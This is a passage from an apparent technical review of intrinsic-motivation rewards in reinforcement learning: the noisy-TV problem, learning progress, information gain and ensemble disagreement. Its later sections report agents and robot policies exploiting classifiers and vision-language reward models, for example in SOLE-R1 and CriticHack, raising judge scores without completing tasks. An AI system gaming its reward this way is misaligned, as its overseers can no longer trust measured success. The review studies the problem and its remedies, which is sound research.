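Liu, Zhang and colleagues considered giving the agent a reward of ln p(a) − ln(1/K), where p(a) is the probability the model gives to the action taken and K is the number of actions. With four actions, near certainty in the action taken earns about +1.4, while a probability of 0.001 earns about −5.5. This reward needs a small weight to keep the largest penalties from overwhelming the task's reward, but at a weight of 0.1 the best possible inference earns only 0.14.

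They chose a reward with fixed limits. The model scores each action from −5 to 5, and the reward is

(score of the action taken − highest score among the others) / 10

Suppose the agent moved right, but the model scores up at −1, down at −5, left at 5 and right at −5. This reward is then −1, its lowest possible value. A reward based on the logarithm of the probabilities computed from these scores is −8.62, and a reward for naming the correct action is 0.

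In FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into a hole, agents with the simple reward succeeded about 30% of the time during training. Those with the logarithmic reward reached about 53%, but their results varied widely. The bounded reward did best, though its weight mattered. In Sokoban, a weight of 0.5 cut the success rate from 58% to 29% because the agent learned to prioritize making its actions easy to explain over solving the puzzle.

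Across all the tasks, the full system succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 71% for a similar system that only looked ahead. The reward may not be the main reason for this performance, because having the model infer its previous action, without rewarding correct answers, alone raised success from 56% to 76%.

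## What if some errors can never be learned away?

In the three-state example, the agent stayed with a coin whose average log-loss could never fall below 0.693. Even a perfect classifier has an average loss of 1.79 on the roll of a die and 6.91 on a picture drawn from 1,000 equally likely ones, so an agent rewarded with log-loss prefers the picture to the die or the coin. Researchers call this attraction to randomness the noisy-TV problem.

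### A television in a maze

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on prediction error alone in dozens of environments, including 48 Atari games. They did not see the problem in any of the games, so they built the television into an environment designed to produce it.

Their simulated maze has nine rooms. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal and can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal. With an added reward for errors in predicting the next picture's features, they typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent one more action, which changed the channel at random.

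The television drastically slowed learning, whether the features came from a fixed random network or from an inverse dynamics model. Inverse dynamics features are supposed to ignore whatever the agent can't control, but they gave little protection here because the agent controls when the channel changes.

This is weaker than the thought experiment, in which the agent never leaves the screen. With enough training, some agents learned to reach the goal consistently. But they were also earning the task's reward, and a few lucky visits to the goal may have been enough to draw them away from the screen. An agent with only the intrinsic reward would not have the task's reward to draw it away.

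### Three causes that look the same

Burda and colleagues note that missing information or an inadequate model can also trap an agent, even when the environment isn't random.

Imagine three lamps, each of which is red half the time and green half the time:

- The first lamp's colour is a fresh coin flip on every visit.
- The second lamp matches a switch in another room, which changes at random between visits and which the classifier can't see.
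- The third lamp is green when exactly one of two visible switches is up, but the classifier can only add up a weighted vote from each switch, and no choice of weights beats even odds.

The classifier's average loss stays at 0.693 forever on all three lamps. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) argues that a single loss value can't be used to separate learnable structure from randomness, and proposes looking for progress in the model's parameters instead. Nothing would make the first lamp predictable, but the second would become predictable if the agent could see into the other room, and a larger classifier would learn to predict the third.

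Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, describe a robot arm moving a bunch of keys. The keys follow the laws of physics, but it is so hard to predict where each one will end up that the robot could play with them indefinitely. For the robot's model, the keys are like the third lamp.

Most remedies aim to lead the agent away from all three lamps. That is right for the first lamp, but avoiding the other two means giving up on something a better-equipped agent could learn.

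### Rewarding the fall in error

Schmidhuber's remedy from 1991 was to reward learning progress. In Schmidhuber's design, a second network, the confidence module C, learns to predict how large the world model's error will be in a given situation. Both networks train after each step, and the agent's reward is the change in the prediction:

r = C(before training) − C(after training)

In the three-state example, the learnable state's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.405 and then to 0.288, so an agent rewarded for the decrease earns 0.288 and then 0.118. Its total reward from that state can't exceed the starting loss of 0.693. The coin's expected loss rises from 0.693 to 0.752 after one flip, so the agent earns −0.059 for that flip. The loss peaks after the second flip and then drifts back toward 0.693, so the total reward from the coin approaches zero the longer the agent stays.

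Schmidhuber tested the idea in a world of 100 states that reacted partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The model's error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent found the states where the model could still improve and concentrated on them. The test didn't include an agent rewarded for raw error, so it can't show how much of the gain came from rewarding progress rather than error.

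### Why progress is hard to measure

Kim and colleagues, in their work on progress curiosity, start from an ideal version of the reward:

r = L(θ) − L(θ′)

Here θ and θ′ are the model's parameters before and after it learns from the new data, and L is its average loss over a fixed set of test situations. Computing L after every step would take too long, and an agent in an unfamiliar place doesn't know which situations to include in the test.

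A common shortcut compares the two models on the latest example only:

r = ln q(y | x, new model) − ln q(y | x, old model)

*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) gives this formula for observations of the next state, and says that pure noise earns no reward because it doesn't improve the model's predictions. That is correct once the model has learned the odds. Before then, the reward includes the new model's adjustment to a random outcome, because the new model has just trained on the example it is scoring. The table shows the effect in the three-state example.

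| Reward | Learnable state, first three visits | Coin, first three visits (average) |
|---|---|---|

| Fall in expected error | 0.288, 0.118, 0.065 | −0.059, −0.013, 0.001 |
| Fall in error on the example just seen | 0.288, 0.118, 0.065 | 0.288, 0.262, 0.225 |

With the shortcut, the coin gives a higher reward than the learnable state from the second visit on. The coin's reward fades roughly as 1/n after n flips, so the agent isn't stuck there forever, but the learnable state's reward fades faster, as 1/n². Scoring both models on an example before either has trained on it would avoid the problem.

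The same paper shows that the shortcut doesn't work for every kind of model. An in-context learner adapts to the history in its input without changing its parameters. Its prediction errors can't in general be used to compute the reward, because the formula requires the model to score an example it has already seen.

Luck also makes small improvements hard to detect. Suppose one label is correct 70% of the time and the classifier gives it a probability of 0.7. The loss is then 0.357 when that label is correct and 1.204 when it isn't. To measure a fall of 0.01 in the average loss with a standard error of 0.005, the agent would need about 12,000 examples before training and another 12,000 after. Scoring the old and new models on the same examples removes most of this noise, but requires keeping the old model.

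How old should it be? If it is only one update old, the two models are nearly identical and the reward is tiny. If it is very old, the reward reflects progress that has already ended. Storing many past models also takes a lot of memory, and Kim and colleagues found more than three impractical. Their solution, γ-Progress, keeps one extra model whose parameters slowly follow the current ones:

θ(old) ← γ θ(old) + (1 − γ) θ(new)

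With γ set to 0.9995, the old model is in effect an average over roughly the last 2,000 updates. The reward is the old model's loss minus the current model's loss.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* stores no old model at all. A second network g learns to predict the error that the previous model would have made in a given situation, and the reward is

r = g(o, a) − ln(current model's mean squared error)

where o is the observation, a is the action and g predicts the error on the same logarithmic scale. This is close to the 1991 confidence module. Under simplifying assumptions, including bell-curve noise, the paper proves that an idealised form of the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. It also proves that replacing the average with the error of a single earlier model can make the reward negative even when the agent has learned something.

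### Rewarding a change in beliefs

An agent can also keep a range of possible models, with a probability for each, and earn reward when new data shifts those probabilities. The usual measure is the information gain,

r = KL divergence from p(θ) to p(θ | new data)

where p(θ) is the probability of parameters θ before the observation. If the new data leaves every probability unchanged, the reward is zero, however surprising the observation was.

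Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, used simpler versions based on counting. The agent estimates the probability of each next state from how often it has followed a given action. One version of the reward adds up how far those estimates move:

r = Σ |p(new) − p(old)|

The other two use the change in entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimates. After c trials of an action with random results, all three shrink roughly as 1/c.

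The first test had ten states and ten actions. In nine states, every action had a fixed result, while in the tenth, every action led to a random state. The table shows how far the agents' estimates were from the true probabilities, measured by total divergence.

| Steps taken | Random search | Reward for entropy change |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2.97 | 67.73 |
| 4,096 | 2.74 | 10.57 |
| 16,384 | 4.11 | 2.44 |
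| 65,536 | 2.03 | 0.76 |
| 262,144 | 1.07 | 0.35 |

The informed agent did far worse than random search at first, because it had to discover where there was something to learn. It later did better, and its advantage grew with the size of the environment. With 100 states and 100 actions, it needed 26 million steps to bring the estimated entropy within 1% of its true value, while random search needed 1.6 billion.

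In these tests the agent went straight to the random state, which was right because its task was to learn the unknown odds. Information gain rewards an agent for visiting a random state only until the agent has learned the odds.

The delay can be long. Suppose the agent in the three-state example begins by treating every possible bias of each state's label as equally likely. Over the first three visits, its information gain is 0.193, 0.072 and 0.038 in the learnable state and averages 0.193, 0.169 and 0.140 for the coin. After n visits, the gain is about 1/(2n²) in the learnable state and 1/(2n) for the coin. An agent that always chose the larger gain would therefore flip the coin about 10,000 times by its hundredth visit to the learnable state. Unlike the agent rewarded for error, it would keep returning to the learnable state, but it would spend most of its time checking that the coin was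 fair.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, the information-gain reward converges to zero as the agent learns. This matters when the agent also has a task to perform, because an exploration bonus that never fades permanently changes what the agent is trying to maximise, and the final policy may not be the best one for the task.

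The drawback is that the agent needs probabilities over models instead of a single model. These are easy to compute with a table of counts, but a deep network requires an approximation, and Kim and colleagues consider the existing ones impractical for modern networks.

A log-loss reward can mislead even a perfect forecaster, as Viteri and colleagues show with an imaginary machine. The machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off. Play mode keeps the display on, showing random digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows. An agent that maximises its discounted log-loss always chooses play, even though it already forecasts the display as well as possible.

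Viteri and colleagues also found information-gain rewards whose best policies learn less than they could, so the way the gains are added up matters. For example, a discount can make a quick partial answer worth more than a complete answer that comes later. The undiscounted total avoids this when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent considers each of them possible, because it always gives a higher score to a policy whose experience is strictly more informative.

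### Rewarding disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta apply ensemble disagreement to five models of the environment, each trained on its own random sample of the agent's experience. Given a situation x and an action a, each model i makes a prediction fᵢ, and the reward is the variance of the predictions:

r = average of ‖fᵢ(x, a) − f̄(x, a)‖²

where f̄ is the average prediction. DISDAIN applies the same principle to classifiers of skills.

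Suppose the five models predict a coin flip, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average, so all five predictions approach 0.5. Their disagreement after n flips is about 0.25/n, or 0.0025 after 100 flips, while even the best prediction still has a squared error of 0.25. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020) uses the same argument to treat disagreement as an approximation of information gain.

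Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta checked this with pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by another 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. Prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In a maze like the one Burda and colleagues used, rewarding disagreement worked about as well as rewarding prediction error when there was no television, and better when there was one.

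The researchers also tested disagreement on a real robot arm. After 700 interactions, the robot touched unfamiliar objects in about 67% of its attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent rewarded for prediction error. The comparison with prediction error isn't entirely fair. Disagreement doesn't depend on what happens next, so the researchers could calculate directly how to change the policy to increase it. The agent rewarded for prediction error had to learn by trial and error, and that alone may explain much of the gap.

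An ensemble can fail when its models agree on a wrong prediction. If all five predict 0.9 and the outcome is 0, the squared error is 0.81, but the reward is zero because they agree. This is likely when the models share the same limitations. Five copies of the weighted-vote classifier would all settle on even odds for the third lamp, and the agent would leave it. An ensemble can also fail when its models keep disagreeing about noise, because 0.25/n applies to a single coin flipped repeatedly, and a complicated environment rarely repeats itself so exactly.

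### Progress compared with disagreement

Kim and colleagues compared these rewards directly. Their agent stands in the middle of a simulated room and can only turn to look at one of four areas. In one version, the Mixture World, the areas contain something motionless, something that moves back and forth, something that moves at random, and an "animate" character or pair. Animate characters follow more complicated rules, such as chasing each other or hiding when the agent looks. The researchers used eight animate behaviours, some with added randomness. The other version, the Noise World, has three random movers and one animate area.

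The table shows each agent's final predictive performance relative to an agent that looked around at random, so 1 means no improvement. The last column counts the behaviours for which the agent fixated on noise, meaning that it watched the animate area much less than the random agent did in the Noise World.

| Reward | Mixture World | Noise World | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
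| Progress since the last update | 2.20 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement of three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

Rewarding error was worse than looking around at random in both worlds. Rewarding disagreement did little better, because the three models never converged on the same prediction for the random movers. Rewarding progress since the last update kept the agent away from the noise, but for seven of the eight behaviours it paid no more attention to the animate area than a random agent would, because its two models were too similar to produce a useful signal. The γ-Progress agent watched the animate area early in training and turned away as its predictions became accurate, as expected from the self-improvement argument.

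This is the clearest evidence that the choice of remedy matters, but the exact ratios call for caution because the 13.79 has a standard error of 5.29 and the researchers plot the best five of ten runs. The agents also received the positions of objects instead of pictures, and their models were given in advance which objects affected each other. Disagreement might have done better with more than three models, but memory limits prevented the researchers from using more.

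### Newer tests, with the remote control in the agent's hand

Recent tests often let the agent trigger the noise. In the test used in *CIG* (2026), a method that builds on ensemble disagreement, one action overwrites part of the picture with unpredictable content but doesn't change the task. The agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears, so an agent rewarded for prediction error could collect reward without limit by repeating that action and never attempt the task.

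*Beyond Noisy-TVs* includes a test of this kind, in which a car explores the positions and speeds it can reach in a valley. In the noisy version, an extra action freezes the car and returns random numbers as the observation. The table shows the share of 100 regions that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
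| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |

Adding noise reduced exploration least in agents rewarded for learning progress. Without noise, however, these agents explored less than those rewarded for disagreement or plain prediction error. Their lead over disagreement in the noisy version is uncertain because their results varied by about 15 percentage points between runs.

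The last row is another remedy, which trains a network to predict how noisy each outcome will be and subtracts that from the error:

r = squared error − λ · predicted variance

where λ is a weight. Bhaskara and Wang's reward also subtracts an estimate of irreducible error. Unlike AGAC, which could subtract the entropy exactly, these agents have to learn the noise level while they explore. If the estimate is too low, noise still earns reward. If it is too high, the agent gets nothing for real discoveries. In a version of the digit test, the subtracted reward favoured the random transitions for a while and took about 400 training steps to reach zero, while the learning-progress reward took about 150.

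In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, the learning-progress agent reached more places than the other agents both when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when doing nothing produced a random photograph (1,340). Without noise, an agent rewarded for distance from earlier states in the episode did slightly better.

However, an agent that covers more places doesn't necessarily learn more. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) judges a large collection of intrinsic rewards by the world models they produce. It trains the models on data that agents collected without a task, then tests how well the models support control tasks. This is a better test for the self-improvement argument than counting the places an agent visits.

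### One policy makes surprises and another removes them

Fickinger, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Explore and Control with Adversarial Surprise*, don't try to estimate which errors are reducible. They have a second policy try to get away from them. Two policies, Explore and Control, take turns steering the same agent. A model estimates the probability p(o) of each observation o from what the agent has seen, and the rewards are

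- Control: the sum of ln p(o) over its own turn
- Explore: minus the sum of ln p(o) over Control's turn

Control therefore earns more for familiar observations. Explore earns the log-loss, but only on what the agent observes after Control takes over.

Suppose Control's turn lasts ten steps and only the last five count, as in the version that worked best. Suppose also that a television gives a log-loss of 4 per step and an empty room gives 0.1. If Explore leaves the agent at the television, it earns 0.5 when Control can switch the television off or reach the empty room within five steps, and 20 when Control can't do either in time. Explore therefore has to move on from any television that Control has learned to switch off or escape.

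Fickinger and colleagues prove that this game takes the agent to within T steps of every state, where T is the length of Control's turn. They assume that no two states can produce the same observation, that Control can always reach a quiet place in T steps, and that the agent can get back just as quickly. The guarantee doesn't apply where noise is everywhere or can't be turned off.

The method was tested in grid worlds with dark rooms, rooms of flashing lights, and switches that stop the flashing. The agent visited more rooms than an agent trained with random network distillation, which was distracted by the lights, and an agent trained only to avoid surprise, which stayed in the dark rooms. In a two-room version, Control first learned to walk to the dark room. Explore then learned to take the agent to the far corner of the noisy room, too far for Control to get back in time. Control then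 learned to shut the door of the dark room during its first turn, which made it harder for Explore to get out.

In several Atari games, with three runs each and no task reward, the agent scored higher than both of those alternatives. This is promising evidence for exploration. But the grid worlds contained the mixture of noise and quiet places that the theory requires, and the experiments didn't include learning progress or ensemble disagreement. The model of observations also starts over in every episode, so the agent can explore widely and learn useful habits without ending up with a better model of its environment.

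## Can the agent exploit the classifier without learning about the world?

Randomness can keep an agent's reward high even when its classifier is as good as possible. Faults in the classifier can have the same effect in an environment with no randomness. A neural network may give absurd answers to unusual inputs, forget old examples while it trains on new ones, or learn too slowly to keep up with the policy, and an agent rewarded for misclassifications can exploit any of these faults.

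### A test for exploitation

An agent is exploiting its classifier if it keeps collecting reward while the classifier's accuracy on independent data does not rise. Independent data means labelled examples that cover the situations the designer cares about and that the agent's current policy did not choose. An agent watching coin flips also meets this condition, because the outcomes are random. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can train a larger classifier for longer on the same data. If the larger classifier does better, the errors come from the agent's classifier rather than from randomness in the labels.

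A high loss alone does not show that an agent is exploiting its classifier. The playroom agent of Haber and colleagues was not doing so, since its classifier did better on independent tests than a random agent's, even though its loss was rising. The raw-error agents of Hong and colleagues do count as exploiting their inverse model, because the model got worse, although its error was squared error rather than log-loss.

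### Strange inputs

Suppose a classifier infers a robot's actions from camera images and usually gives the correct action a probability of 0.9, for a reward of 0.105. If the robot shakes its camera, the blur may cut that probability to 0.01 and raise the reward to 4.605, although the robot has found nothing new. The agent in *PROWL* that swung its view around did something similar. The program records which action the robot took, so each blurred image becomes a correctly labelled training example, and the classifier may learn to infer actions despite the blur. But the robot can spoil images in many other ways, and training on spoiled images may do little for accuracy on clear ones.

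One remedy is to keep the policy closer to a reference policy, though the agent then explores somewhat less. Another is to make the classifier's output change more gradually. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on blended images to get a smoother reward that would be easier to learn from. For example, a blend of 70% of an image labelled 1 and 30% of an image labelled 0 gets the label 0.7. Smoothing plausibly also removes some sudden errors, but their comparisons of robot performance don't isolate that effect.

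### Rare mistakes with huge rewards

Log-loss has no upper limit, so the reward from one mistake can exceed the reward from everything else the agent does. Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 999 steps and a probability of one in a million on one more. The agent receives a total of about 10 for the 999 steps and 13.8, or 58% of the overall reward, for the last one.

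The algorithm that trains the policy then makes the actions before that step more likely, including actions that had nothing to do with the mistake. The mistake affects the classifier less, because the gradient of log-loss with respect to a score cannot exceed 1. Capping the reward is a simple remedy. With a cap of 2, the same mistake would account for 17% of the total. Bounded rewards of the kind that helped agents learn skills have the same effect. This danger follows from the formula, but measuring how much harm it does in practice would require an experiment.

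### Places the classifier has forgotten

An agent can earn the same reward repeatedly if its classifier forgets. Suppose a classifier can be accurate in only one of two rooms at a time. After training in one room, it gives correct labels a probability of 0.9 there and 0.3 in the other room. The agent earns 1.204 per step when it enters a room and 0.105 by the time it leaves, so it can keep earning reward forever by going back and forth. The classifier's average loss on independent data from both rooms stays at 0.655 after every trip.

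Rewarding learning progress does not solve this problem. The loss falls by 1.099 during each stay and rises again while the agent is in the other room, but the reward does not measure the rise. Bhaskara and Wang started from a reward that would measure it, based on the change in error over everything the agent has seen.

In *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity*, Hwang, Hong and colleagues (2023) measured forgetting in agents trained with random network distillation, which rewards prediction error rather than classification error. In the Atari game Jamesbond, every attempt begins with the same picture and the agent can't turn back. The reward for that first picture rose throughout training, though it should have fallen as the agent saw the picture repeatedly.

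The researchers traced the cause in a grid of 100 squares, where an agent wandered at random from the centre and could not re-enter the starting square. When every attempt lasted 200 steps, the network's error on the starting square fell. When each attempt lasted ten steps longer than the one before, the error rose, because the network spent longer and longer training on other squares between starts. An agent's network therefore forgets more as the agent gets better at surviving.

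Hwang, Hong and colleagues tested how much harm forgetting does by giving agents a reward of 1/√N for visiting a state N times and shrinking the counts slightly at every iteration. In a grid world with six rooms, agents with permanent counts reached an average return of 0.6 within 10 million steps. Shrinking the counts by 0.05% per iteration lowered the return, and shrinking them by 0.1% left the agents with almost no return. At 0.1% per iteration, a count of 1,000 falls to 6.7 after 5,000 iterations without a visit, and the reward for revisiting that state rises from 0.03 to 0.39.

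Their remedy is to keep several networks. When the error jumps to more than ten times its recent average, the program stores the current network and starts a new one. When the agent returns to a place that closely resembles the site of such a split, the program brings back the stored network. Over 100 million frames, this raised the average score in Jamesbond from 2,946 to 13,073 and in Frostbite from 2,282 to 9,392. In Montezuma's Revenge the score fell from 210 to zero, and the researchers suspect that splits in the wrong places were the cause. A remedy that takes fewer resources is to keep training on old examples, as Hong and colleagues did with their robots.

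These experiments show that the reward for familiar places can come back, and that this can ruin exploration. The researchers imposed the forgetting directly on the visit counts, so the experiments do not show an agent shuttling between places because its network has forgotten them.

Some renewed reward can be useful. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) describes "detachment", in which an agent uses up the reward near the edge of unexplored territory and never returns to cross it. One of the earliest intrinsic rewards, in Richard Sutton's Dyna-Q+ agent of 1990, grew with the time since the agent's last visit. Sutton chose the rule for that growth, whereas forgetting depends on what else the network trains on.

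### A policy that outruns its classifier

Between classifier updates, the agent can repeatedly cause the same misclassification for the same reward. In the learnable state of the three-state example, the agent earns a total of 4.62 from 100 visits if the classifier updates after each one, and 69.3 if it updates only after all 100. Delay alone is wasteful but isn't exploitation, because the classifier eventually learns.

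The agent exploits the classifier if its policy always moves to another mistake before the classifier improves overall. This is easiest when the labels depend on the policy. Suppose a classifier predicts whether the agent will turn left or right, and gives left a probability of 0.9. The agent earns 2.303 for each right turn until the classifier learns to expect right turns, and then it can switch back to left. The classifier keeps learning the agent's latest habit but nothing about the environment.

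More frequent classifier updates and smaller policy updates both help. Singh and colleagues also avoid outdated rewards by storing what the robot saw and did, but not the reward, which they recalculate with the latest classifier each time they train the policy. AGAC, by contrast, deliberately uses a slow predictor to keep its bonus from vanishing. GAEX failed when one network trained ten times as often as another, which shows that relative speed matters, but the case for endless cycling of this kind still rests mostly on argument.

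### Agents that look for false success

The strongest measurements of agents exploiting classifiers come from a neighbouring field, in which robots are rewarded using a goal classifier. The classifier learns from pictures of a finished task, such as a mug standing on a coaster, and estimates the probability p that a new picture shows success. The robot's reward is ln p. Designers use this method because a picture of the result is easier to supply than a formula for it.

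These agents seek one kind of error, failures that the classifier labels as successes, whereas an agent with a misclassification reward would gain from any error. The table compares the two rewards in four situations.

| What the picture shows | Classifier's probability of success | Goal reward, ln p | Misclassification reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.105 |
| Failure | 0.9 | −0.105 | 2.303 |
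| Success | 0.1 | −2.303 | 2.303 |
| Failure | 0.1 | −2.303 | 0.105 |

Only the false success in the second row gives a high reward under both rules. A goal-seeking agent has no reason to look for successes that its classifier misses, and it gets as much reward from real success as from false success. An agent that explores with a misclassification reward also gets a correct label at every step, so its classifier has a chance to fix the mistake, whereas a goal classifier gets corrections only if someone supplies them. Experiments with goal classifiers are therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can find a network's faults, but weaker evidence that those faults would last in a misclassification loop.

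### Labelling visited states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) proposed a remedy called VICE in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*. VICE keeps training the classifier during reinforcement learning, using the user's pictures as examples of success and every state the policy visits as an example of failure.

It may seem odd to label the robot's real successes as failures, but the user's examples balance them. As in adversarial imitation, the ideal probability of success is u/(u + d), where u is now a state's share of the success examples and d its share of the visits. A strange picture that fooled the old classifier does not appear among the success examples, so u is zero and its probability drops to zero. A real success with u and d both at 0.2 keeps a probability of 0.5. (The formula that Fu, Singh and colleagues use also takes account of how likely the policy was to choose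 each action.)

One experiment compared VICE with a classifier trained once, before reinforcement learning, on success examples and states from a random policy. A third agent received a reward of 1 whenever it was truly in the goal region. The table gives the final distance from the goal, averaged over five runs, for the version of each method that aims for success at every step.

| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | True success signal |
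|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Walking on four legs | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The walking robot started 3 metres from its goal, so it made almost no progress with the fixed classifier. VICE did better than the true signal on two tasks, probably because its probabilities rise gradually as the robot approaches the goal, while the true signal is zero until the robot arrives.

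Singh and colleagues then tried the idea on a real robot arm, with 80 pictures of success for each task. They also had the program ask a person, at regular intervals, whether a state was a success. It chose the state that the classifier had given the highest probability of success since the last question. This is a good way to choose because the policy moves toward states with high probabilities, so the classifier's mistakes that matter are among them. Asking about the states where the classifier was most uncertain worked less well.

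| Task | Fixed classifier | Visited states as failures | Questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

Each figure is a success rate over ten trials. The combined method needed 25 to 75 answers per task and at most about four hours of practice.

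Both papers attribute the fixed classifier's failures to exploitation. Their tables fit that explanation but do not prove it, because they show how far the robot got, not how highly the classifier rated the result. A robot can also fail because its classifier gives every state nearly the same low score, which offers it no guidance.

Fixed classifiers do not always fail. In *SERL*, a software package for training robots, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) warn that a policy can discover "adversarial" states that fool the classifier, and they offer VICE as a solution. Yet they used ordinary success classifiers for routing a cable and moving an object between bins, and the trained robots succeeded in all 100 trials of each task. Training began with 20 human demonstrations, and half of every training batch came from earlier data such as these. This may have kept the robots close to situations like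 those the classifier was trained on, though the paper does not test this explanation.

*PAKT* (2026), a robot-learning system, also freezes its classifier but prepares it more carefully. For each task, a person collects about 1,500 examples of success and 3,000 of failure. The failures deliberately include near misses, such as a memory module that sits crookedly or touches the wrong slot. This should leave fewer false successes for the policy to find, if people can anticipate the relevant mistakes.

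### When every visited state counts as a failure

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) point out in *MURAL* that when visited states are labelled as failures, a well-trained classifier can sharply separate the success examples from everything the agent has done. States halfway to the goal then get a probability close to zero, just like states that lead nowhere, so the reward doesn't show the agent that it is making progress. Common ways of softening the classifier, such as stopping its training early, can create misleading peaks in the reward. In one of their tests, an agent trained with VICE got stuck because its reward favoured positions with coordinates close to the goal's.

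MURAL changes the classifier to reflect how little it knows about rarely visited states. To score a state s, it considers two copies of the training data. One copy has s added as a success, and the other has s added as a failure. It fits a classifier to each copy and calculates

r = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

where p₁ is the probability of success at s according to the classifier that saw s as a success, and p₀ is the probability of failure at s according to the one that saw it as a failure. If s is unlike anything in the data, both classifiers can easily accept the label they received, so p₁ and p₀ are both close to 1 and r is close to 1/2. If the data already contains many failures like s, the first classifier can't make success likely there, and r is small.

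The result is exact if the classifier treats every state separately. Suppose s appears G times among the success examples and N times among the visits. With one added success, the best estimate of p₁ is (G + 1)/(N + G + 1). With one added failure, the best estimate of p₀ is (N + 1)/(N + G + 1). The reward is therefore

r = (G + 1) / (N + G + 2)

In MURAL, a state outside the success examples earns a reward of 1/2 before the first visit, 1/10 after eight visits and 1/100 after 98. With an ordinary classifier, the reward would drop to zero after one visit. MURAL's reward therefore acts as a kind of visit-count bonus, but a neural network also gives higher scores to new states that resemble the success examples, so the agent explores toward the goal.

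Fitting two classifiers for every state would take far too long. Li, Gupta and colleagues therefore train one network in advance so that a single small update approximates each fit. In simulations with five runs per method, MURAL learned faster than VICE on mazes, robot-arm tasks, walking and moving an object with a robotic hand. It did much worse without the advance training, and also when its exploration bonus came from a classifier that had seen no success examples.

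These results show better exploration, but they don't show better protection against exploitation. Under MURAL, a strange input that the classifier has never seen would earn about 1/2, which is more than an ordinary failure earns. The reward should then fade as the agent revisits that input, because each visit adds another failure to the data.

### What newer reward models reveal

Researchers now also use large vision-language models to judge robots, and two studies from 2026 measured both the judge's score and the real outcome. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks, with a model's estimate of progress as the only reward. The robots reached a success rate of at least 50% on 7 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, and on 5 tasks with Gemini 3 Pro. In most failures with these judges, the estimated progress was high but the true progress was low.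 The policies had learned to raise the score without solving the task, which is direct evidence of exploitation.

With the researchers' own judge, trained on videos of good and bad attempts, robots reached 50% on 24 tasks. When they failed, the estimated and true progress were more often both low. Training the judge on expert videos alone substantially increased exploitation. A judge apparently needs failures in its training data, which is also the idea behind VICE and the near misses in *PAKT*.

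Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found a form of exploitation that is easier to overlook in a simulated robot that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They improved a partly trained policy using either a frozen reward model called Robometer or, for comparison, the simulator's record of task completion. They counted a "wrong-object failure" when the robot opened the upper drawer and didn't complete the task.

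| Training reward | Change in success | Change in wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Another reward model, RoboReward-8B | +5.9 points | +11.6 points |
| True completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Anyone watching only the success rate would have thought training was going well. The effect carried over to a real robot, where wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on true completion. *Robometer* (2026), which introduced the model, had already reported that RoboReward often gave its top score to robots handling the wrong object.

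The reward model had also looked accurate before training, when it scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But most failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise. Against wrong-object failures, successes scored higher only 54% of the time. The same problem could affect the test for exploitation in an exploring agent, because an average over all independent data can hide a fault in the few situations the agent has learned to use.

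An outcome can become more common without scoring higher than success. If training maximises the score while keeping the policy close to its starting point, the ideal policy multiplies the starting probability of each attempt by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's score and β sets how strongly training keeps the policy near that starting point. At the start, 17.2% of attempts succeeded, with an average score of 0.64, and 14.1% were wrong-object failures, with an average of 0.61. The average over all attempts was 0.32, so the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. If every attempt had the average score for its kind and β were 1, success would rise to 23.2% and wrong-object failure to 18.4%, while the other failures would become less common.

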